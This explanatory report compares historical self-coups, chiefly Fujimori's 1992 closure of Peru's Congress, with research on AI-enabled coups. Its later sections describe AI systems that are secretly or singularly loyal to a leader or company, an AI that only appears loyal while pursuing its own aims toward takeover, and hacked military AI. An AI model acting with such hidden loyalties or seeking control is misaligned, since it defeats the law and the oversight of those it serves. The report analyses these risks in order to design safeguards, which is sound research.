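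South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. He cited "pro-North Korean anti-state forces", but his more immediate problem was an opposition majority in the National Assembly. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, says one cause of the crisis was Yoon's earlier politicization of the security sector, which resembles Montesinos's work on army promotions. Yoon sent elite units to occupy key institutions, and the plan included arresting the leaders of both main parties. But the 190 legislators who reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. On 14 December the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes, four more than it needed.

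Accounts differ on what gave the legislators time. According to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, the Speaker had to climb a wall to get into the Assembly, and apparently only the soldiers' self-restraint prevented a complete takeover. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* instead credits citizens, some of whom blocked armoured vehicles with their bodies. These explanations depend on each other, since unarmed people can hold up soldiers only if the soldiers don't shoot. Yoon's commanders sent troops to the Assembly, but the troops did not use enough force to stop the vote. In Lima, soldiers surrounded Congress on the first night, and the presiding officers of both chambers were soon under house arrest.

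El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, tried to expand his power first with soldiers and then through elections. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) describes how he entered the Legislative Assembly in 2020 with 50 heavily armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a security loan. He threatened to dissolve the Assembly if legislators did not comply within a week. The army supported him, but the Supreme Court ruled a few days later that he had violated the constitution, and he withdrew the threat. In February 2021 his party won a supermajority, and on 1 May the new legislature dismissed the country's top judges and the attorney general.

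Meléndez-Sánchez and Levitsky, in Good Authority, call the 2021 dismissals a classic autogolpe. They stress that Bukele, like Fujimori, was a popular outsider who was elected to clean up politics and acted during a severe crisis. The episode would not meet Cameron's 1998 definition, however, because Bukele left the legislature open and did not suspend the constitution. Fujimori shut Congress because he could not win a majority in it, whereas Bukele used his majority to remove judges whom his soldiers had failed to intimidate.

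### How often do self-coups succeed?

Researchers who count self-coups disagree about what to include. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, drew on eight datasets and his own research, and found no consensus even on where and when self-coups had happened. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, use a much wider category that also includes slow expansions of power in dictatorships. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright reported results from their own dataset, Colpus, in Asia Times just after Yoon's attempt. Pion-Berlin and colleagues recoded cases from the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which has since grown to 1,161 coups, attempts and conspiracies of every kind between 1945 and early 2026.

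| Researchers | What they count | Period | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Moves by a chief executive to obstruct or shut down another branch of government | 1951–2021 | 31 |
| Chin and Wright, in Asia Times | Illegal acts by democratically elected leaders to stay in office or expand their power | 1945–2024 | 46 |
| Goldsmith | Rapid, illegitimate moves by sitting leaders to keep or extend power | 1950–2022 | 147, plus 90 that did not fully qualify |
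| Baturo and Tolstrup | Any takeover of further power by a sitting leader, including gradual ones | 1918–2019 | 495, by 279 leaders |

Estimates of how often elected leaders succeed in self-coups seem to conflict. Pion-Berlin and colleagues find that 18 of 21 attempts succeeded under dictatorships and both succeeded in parliamentary systems, but only two of seven succeeded in presidential democracies, those in Peru and Uruguay. Chin and Wright find that elected leaders succeed more than 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for ordinary coups.

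The two counts of self-coups differ mainly in the number of successes. More than four-fifths of Chin and Wright's 46 attempts succeeded, which means at least 37 successes and at most nine failures. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count four successes and five failures in democracies, or six failures with President Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 US election. The most likely reason for the difference is that Chin and Wright include many power grabs in which nobody closed a legislature. About 40 per cent of their cases were efforts to undermine an election or keep the winner from taking office. Only a quarter involved an emergency declaration, and in roughly one in five the leader suspended or annulled the constitution. Fujimori's method was therefore unusual even among self-coups.

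Famous cases can also mislead. Someone who knew only of Fujimori, Serrano, Castillo and Yoon would conclude that three in four self-coups fail within days. But a president who quietly disqualifies his opponents may never enter the discussion, because this attracts less attention than a failed attempt with soldiers at the doors of parliament. The success rate is also sensitive to single cases. If one more of the seven presidential attempts had succeeded, the rate would be 43 per cent instead of 29. And because leaders choose when to act, even a reliable rate would describe only those who thought their chances were good, not presidents in general.

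Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue that the army's backing determines whether a self-coup succeeds. Every leader in a democracy who managed to shut down another branch of government had that backing, and every one who failed lacked it, except Bukele in 2020. They criticize the political scientist Gretchen Helmke for leaving the army out of her theory. Helmke argues that presidents are most tempted to move against another branch when they lack a majority, see no prospect of a deal and have a great deal at stake. Fujimori fits these conditions well. She also argues that presidents weigh the risk that legislators or judges will punish them. Pion-Berlin and colleagues reply that a president with the army behind him can ignore the punishment, as Fujimori did.

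Officers often wait to see who is winning. In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to retire the entire high court, and Congress voted to depose him a few weeks later. According to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, the army withdrew its support when he refused to leave, so the generals' desertion was partly a result of his failure. Chin and Wright treat open military support as helpful but not always decisive. They find that most failures occur when military and party elites both defect, and that mass protest and foreign condemnation can encourage these defections. Yoon seems to have acted without first securing the support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright consider very unusual.

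Foreign money may also matter after a self-coup. In an illustrative analysis, Goldsmith finds that countries that receive more economic aid afterward tend to be less likely to hold competitive elections. Fujimori agreed to elect a new assembly while lenders were withholding money from Peru.

### The slower route

The main objection to using Peru as a model is that elected leaders no longer need such crude methods. In 2016 the political scientist Nancy Bermeo distinguished executive coups, in which an elected leader seizes power all at once, from executive aggrandizement, in which he weakens the checks on him step by step. Pion-Berlin and colleagues write that a leader using the slower method can have a loyal majority pass laws that enlarge his authority, exploit emergency powers, or call a referendum on a new constitution. Each step can be legal, so opponents have no obvious moment to resist.

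Cameron and Jaramillo attribute the change to the template's main weakness, which was that Fujimori had indisputably broken the constitution, and this discouraged imitation. Hugo Chávez, a lieutenant colonel who failed to seize power in Venezuela by military coup in February 1992, found a safer way. He ran for president in 1998 on a promise to have an assembly rewrite the constitution, won, held a referendum in 1999 and took an overwhelming majority of the assembly's seats. Another referendum in 2009 allowed indefinite re-election. Rafael Correa followed a similar course in Ecuador from 2007, although he stepped down in 2017 and his successor had voters abolish re-election the next year.

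Chávez's sequence of elected assembly, new constitution and re-election closely resembles what Fujimori did after his coup. Fujimori had not planned this sequence, and accepted an elected assembly under pressure from foreign governments. That pressure may therefore have produced the most widely reused part of the Peruvian pattern.

Sudden seizures of power still happen, however. Of the self-coup attempts by elected leaders that Chin and Wright record, a third took place in the past decade. They also find that self-coups have overtaken ordinary coups as the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s. Their broad definition probably includes some events that Bermeo would class differently, but it also includes the 2021 case in Tunisia, where President Kais Saied dismissed parliament in July and was still in power more than three years later.

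Pion-Berlin and colleagues note that gradual erosion may also set the stage for a self-coup, and GIGA describes Yoon's martial law as the culmination of years of democratic backsliding. The order was reversed in Peru, where Fujimori broke the constitution in a single night and later weakened its replacement step by step. A leader may use both methods, and his choice at any moment probably depends on whether he has the votes.

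### When Congress is the aggressor

In both of Bermeo's categories, as in Peru in 1992, the executive attacks the other branches. Peru has not fitted that description well in recent years. In August 2026, the political scientist Omar Coronel argued in *Autocratization without Spectacle* that a coalition in Congress had driven the country's democratic decline for the past four years, while weak presidents took orders from it.

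Coronel traces the instability to 2016, when the commodity boom had ended and a bribery scandal involving the Brazilian construction firm Odebrecht began to threaten almost every leading politician with prosecution. Politicians sought power partly to escape trial. Removing presidents and dissolving Congress became routine tactics, and Keiko Fujimori's Fuerza Popular was the best organized party in these conflicts. Street protests could still check the politicians, and in 2020 protesters forced out Manuel Merino, whom Congress had installed as president after removing Vizcarra.

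In Coronel's view, Castillo's failed self-coup ended this balance because fear of him had united the right and split the coalition opposed to the Fujimori family. Fuerza Popular, the hard-right Renovación Popular and even the nominally Marxist party that had put Castillo forward then governed from Congress. They shielded legislators from investigation and took control of oversight bodies. Security forces killed fifty protesters in 2022 and 2023, and no one was held accountable. The political scientist Carlos Meléndez calls the period "democratic entropy", a decay that no one designed. Coronel replies that scattered votes do not protect the same people year after year unless someone organizes them. His argument is the stronger one on the protection of legislators, though he concedes that the coalition had no plan for a dictatorship.

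The same coalition shaped the 2026 election. It abolished the compulsory primaries meant to reduce the number of candidates, and bans kept the most viable moderates off the ballot. Moderates won a majority of the first-round vote but split it among too many candidates. Keiko Fujimori reached the run-off with 17 per cent of the valid vote and Roberto Sánchez with 12. Fujimori lost among voters in Peru, but ballots cast abroad gave her a narrow victory. Coronel does not allege fraud. He also blames the opposition for failing to unite, and thinks a logistical failure in Lima may have decided who faced Fujimori.

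Keiko Fujimori, like her father in 1990, has no majority in Congress, which would be a reason to worry under Helmke's theory. But she can count on the Senate's leaders, and the Senate makes the final decision on legislation, so she has less to gain than her father did from closing Congress. His constitution abolished the Senate, and her allies restored it after voters had rejected its return in a 2018 referendum. The opposition chairs the lower house, and she lacks the votes to rewrite the constitution or take over the remaining oversight bodies. Coronel leaves open whether these limits will hold. He warns that a weak president may turn to repression, and that Peru's soldiers and police already have legal protection for past and future abuses.

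## What does the case show about AI and power grabs by sitting leaders?

To close Congress, Fujimori needed soldiers to surround the building, officers to pass on the order and officials to keep working for him afterwards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research institute Forethought, that advanced AI could do this kind of work, so a leader would need the support of fewer people.

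They have in mind AI far more capable than anything available when they wrote in April 2025. It would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and it would control robots that could replace soldiers. Until then, they point out, even dictators rely on other people, which spreads power through society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, describes two ways this limits a government. Security forces may overthrow a government that antagonizes them or harms the people they come from, or they may stand aside while others overthrow it. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an institution.

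### Loyal machines and unequal access

Davidson and colleagues call an AI system singularly loyal if it obeys one person or a small group over the law or the institution it serves. They do not expect this by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to use systems that obey the law. But a head of state who is also commander-in-chief can present personal obedience as the normal chain of command, and during a war few people may want to delay deployment by arguing over whom the systems should obey. In one of their scenarios, an army trains robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority if they conflict. Peru's officers faced much the same conflict between the law and their president on the night of 5 April 1992.

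The other danger for a democracy with an ambitious president is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies developing the most advanced AI, or a government could merge their work into one national project. Senior officials could then reserve the strongest systems for themselves on security grounds. A leader with such access could use these systems to plan election campaigns, find loopholes in the constitution or break into military networks.

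Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario in which a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency. He keeps for himself a huge AI workforce skilled in persuasion, political strategy and legal analysis, and his party wins landslide victories. He monitors the population and prosecutes opponents selectively. Then he stages a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own, and nobody can effectively oppose him.

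Fujimori acted in nearly the opposite order. He closed the legislature because he had no majority in it, and his landslide came three years later. A shorter scenario in the same report is closer to his coup. In it, the legislature opposes a president's plans, so he hacks the army's AI systems, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law and disband the legislature.

### Who cites Peru?

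Neither scenario draws on Peru, and Davidson and colleagues never mention Fujimori. In an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether "self-coup" and "autogolpe" meant the same as "executive coup", and Davidson said they did. But he described a mostly gradual process, in which a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains, and he called Venezuela the best case study. Bermeo uses "executive coup" only for sudden power grabs, so someone reading both literatures can easily confuse the two processes.

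William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also discuss self-coups without citing Peru. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they list people who might seize control of an automated army: a country's enemies, employees of the companies that built it, and those already in political power. They call the last possibility a "self-coup". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a different Latin American precedent, the Chilean army's overthrow of an elected president in 1973, to illustrate a sudden takeover by AI itself.

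Writing about AI that examines Fujimori's coup is hard to find. The comparison in the table below is this report's own, based on what happened in Peru.

| Task | Who did it in Peru | Could they have refused? | What advanced AI might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupying Congress | Soldiers under commanders whom Montesinos had helped to promote | Yes, since the order was unlawful, but a lone officer would have had to defy his superiors | Robots loyal to the president would make the soldiers' consent unnecessary |
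| Silencing the press | Soldiers in newsrooms; later, television owners whom Montesinos paid | Yes; Baruch Ivcher refused the money and lost his station | AI could monitor far more outlets, but someone would still have to close or buy them |
| Staffing the courts | Fujimori dismissed judges, and lawyers accepted insecure posts in their place | Yes, at the cost of their careers | Little, unless the law allowed AI to decide cases |
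| Watching opponents | SIN agents who tapped telephones and hid cameras | Yes, and they could also have leaked what they learned | AI could do most of the listening and sorting, leaving few people to object |
| Paying off opponents | Montesinos and a small staff | Recipients could refuse, and his bookkeeper took a tape | AI could keep the accounts, but the legislators would still be people |

AI would save the most labour in surveillance. Davidson and colleagues observe that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and that cheap AI labour would let them watch more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents. Bribery would change much less. Montesinos paid legislators because each had a vote that nobody else could cast, and AI does not change who holds the vote. But AI might make bribery less necessary if a president could use better propaganda to win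 the seats.

### The soldiers who did not refuse

In Peru, the military's ability to disobey was a weak check on Fujimori. Soldiers could have refused to surround Congress, and commanders could have sided with the constitution. But the army had its own quarrel with Congress. Most Peruvians also approved of the closure, so an officer who disobeyed could not have expected much public support. Robots loyal to Fujimori would have produced roughly the same result that April.

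AI would have made much more difference in the failed attempts of Castillo, whom the armed forces refused to support, and Yoon, whose troops held back. Either president might have succeeded if he had commanded an automated force that obeyed him personally. AI therefore matters most where soldiers would otherwise refuse. Because the army backed Fujimori, his success shows little about how much protection a country that relies on such refusal would lose if automated forces replaced its soldiers.

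A leader would not need to automate the whole army. Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups by what soldiers expect to happen. Soldiers dread fighting one another and want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to persuade them that the outcome is already decided. The report mentions a 1981 coup in Ghana that only ten soldiers carried out. Fujimori's occupation of the newsrooms fits this account well, although he was already president. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough for 10 per cent of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to a plotter if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a confused crisis.

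Loyal AI would take preparation, as Fujimori's cooperative high command did. A president who wanted a loyal automated force would have to get it designed, paid for and deployed, probably while the legislature could still question the budget and the courts were still open. Engineers, officials and legislators could refuse before the coup, when they decide whom the machines should obey. They would have more time to think than an officer has on the night of a coup, but they would see less reason for alarm.

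Peru also gives some support to Davidson's view that singular loyalty is more dangerous than exclusive access. He thinks a leader could seize power with loyal military systems alone, because the strategy would be obvious, but he is much less sure that brilliant advice would be enough without them. Fujimori's plan was not especially ingenious, and better advice would not have given San Román any troops.

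### A president without a Montesinos

Fujimori's later years in power support the case for concern better. He depended on Montesinos, whose secret recordings protected Montesinos from dismissal and later helped end Fujimori's presidency. A leader who used AI for surveillance and bookkeeping would have fewer accomplices who could blackmail him and fewer clerks who could leak evidence.

However, he might replace one dangerous subordinate with another. Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its user but works for someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. A president who could not inspect the system himself would have to trust its makers, much as Fujimori had to trust Montesinos. Davidson also raises the possibility that the system might only seem loyal while pursuing aims nobody gave it, in which case the president's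 coup would prepare the way for an AI takeover.

Fujimori also needed money from abroad, which gave other governments some influence over what followed the coup. Davidson and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, whose rulers have less reason to care whether their citizens prosper. By the same reasoning, the rulers of an AI-funded state might care less about foreign lenders. This would apply only to countries with large AI industries.

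Davidson gives roughly a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, by a president or by a company, and calls the number "very made up". The Peruvian evidence cannot make this estimate more reliable, because it can show which kinds of dependence on other people constrained one president, but not whether engineers will manage to remove them.

### Two presidents and one army

The first rule that Davidson and colleagues propose is that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to take part in coups. On 5 April 1992, a system that applied the constitution would have refused Fujimori's order to close Congress, provided it recognized that his decree suspending parts of the constitution was void, but it might have failed to do so. Davidson and colleagues warn that a system trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a loophole that human soldiers would not take seriously,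 and that AI systems often know less about current events than people do and are easier to deceive.

The same rule would have been much harder to apply by 21 April, when members of the closed Congress swore in San Román. An AI system that obeyed whoever held office would have backed Fujimori, while one that applied the constitution would probably have backed San Román. The second system would first have had to decide whether legislators could still declare the presidency vacant after soldiers had shut them out of their chamber. It could not have left that decision to the courts, because Fujimori was purging them.

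Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that an AI system could follow the ruling it predicts the Supreme Court would make if the judges were trying to be reasonable. This would suit a case like Peru's, since the system could predict a ruling even when the court is shut. But it would have to predict how the judges in office before the crisis would rule, or a president could change the prediction by changing who sits on the court.

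If an AI system does nothing when the law is in dispute, whom it protects depends on the timing. Inaction would have protected Congress on the first night, when Fujimori needed soldiers to act, but sixteen days later it would have protected Fujimori, because his troops were already in place. A reasonable rule would be for the system to refuse any order to stop legislators or judges from meeting, whoever gives it, and to leave the choice of president to them. The rule needs an exception for lawful dissolutions such as Vizcarra's in 2019, when officers had to choose between two presidents months before the Constitutional Court ruled.

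Filan objects that people can follow the law too strictly, since the United States began with an illegal act. More recently, the Peruvian officers who tried to overthrow Fujimori in November 1992 relied on the old constitution's right of insurrection. An AI system that accepted his decrees as law would have helped arrest them. Davidson concedes that a naive version of the rule might make the existing order too hard to change. He adds that a country that automates its army will be deciding in advance, whether it means to or not, whom the army supports in a constitutional crisis.

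### Dividing control and sharing access

Davidson and colleagues also want to prevent any one person from controlling enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials or require approval from several senior ones, and judges might be able to veto them. A judicial veto might have stopped Fujimori on 5 April, before he purged the courts. Requiring several generals to approve his orders probably would not have stopped him, because he and Montesinos had influenced who became a general, and dividing control works only if different people choose those who share it.

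The same problem affects the companies. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, imagines leaders who guard against the risk by installing their own allies to supervise AI laboratories. The commenter raises this as something to consider, without endorsing the cynical view behind it, but it is close to what Montesinos did with the army. Davidson would have armies buy from more than one company, so that one company's AI might control a robot while another's could shut it down. This is a sensible defence against secret loyalties, but it would do little against a president whom both systems openly obeyed.

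Shared access would give legislators, auditors and, where it is safe, the public the same AI tools as the president. It would not have helped Congress in 1992, because Congress had no soldiers to defend it and better advice would not have changed that. It might have helped in the later 1990s, when the regime depended on secrecy. A small cable station was able to expose Montesinos, and a few independent bodies with strong AI might similarly expose abuses that everyone else had missed. They would still need people willing to act on what they revealed, as Peruvians were by 2000.

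Companies could write rules against coups into their contracts with governments and into their model specs, the documents describing how an AI system should behave. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues found that existing rules for AI were not designed to address the risk of coups, because AI could not yet help much with one. Their finding does not cover rules that developers have published since. They favour contracts partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But a government can pressure a company, as Fujimori's government pressured Ivcher. Davidson thinks that, as of 2025, companies might be in a weak position to refuse a president who demanded AI without safeguards.

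The report acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that they can still prevent most attempts because many people seize power only when they see an easy opportunity. If Fujimori decided on the coup only after the clash over the security decrees, as Kenney's reading allows, he might have bargained with Congress instead had the army been less cooperative. Gorriti, who thinks Fujimori decided in 1990, would presumably expect him to have used the intervening time to get around any obstacles.

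Some safeguards also move power from one possible usurper to another. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, one of the report's three authors, said that government oversight of AI companies might prevent a coup by a company but make it easier for officials to abuse their power. Audits for secret loyalties have a similar drawback, because they would expose a hidden mechanism that a well-meaning company had built to disable its systems if a government misused them. In a country like Peru in 1992, where the president was the threat, it would matter a great deal whether the overseers answered to him or to the legislature.

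### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar also thinks that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In the future she describes, Americans still vote, but political parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, and voters favour whoever promises the most generous state benefits. A small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what the public believes. She still worries more about deliberate schemes by powerful people than about impersonal economic forces, and thinks the world will probably face such schemes.

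*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, tells a similar story about a fictional company called Apex AI. The company's systems draft most proposals for a government council, evaluate the options and control what information the members receive. By 2035 its executives and those of a partner company could seize the council outright but do not need to.

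Peru in the late 1990s looked somewhat like this from the outside, with regular elections, a sitting Congress and privately owned television, while Montesinos made many of the decisions in secret. But he had to pay legislators, judges and station owners month after month because they all had something he needed. Hadshar expects AI to take over most or all human work, which would leave most people with much less to withhold. But when Fujimori tried to stay for a third term, Peru's economy still ran on human labour, and he still needed a spy chief, a bookkeeper and the cooperation of people who could change sides.
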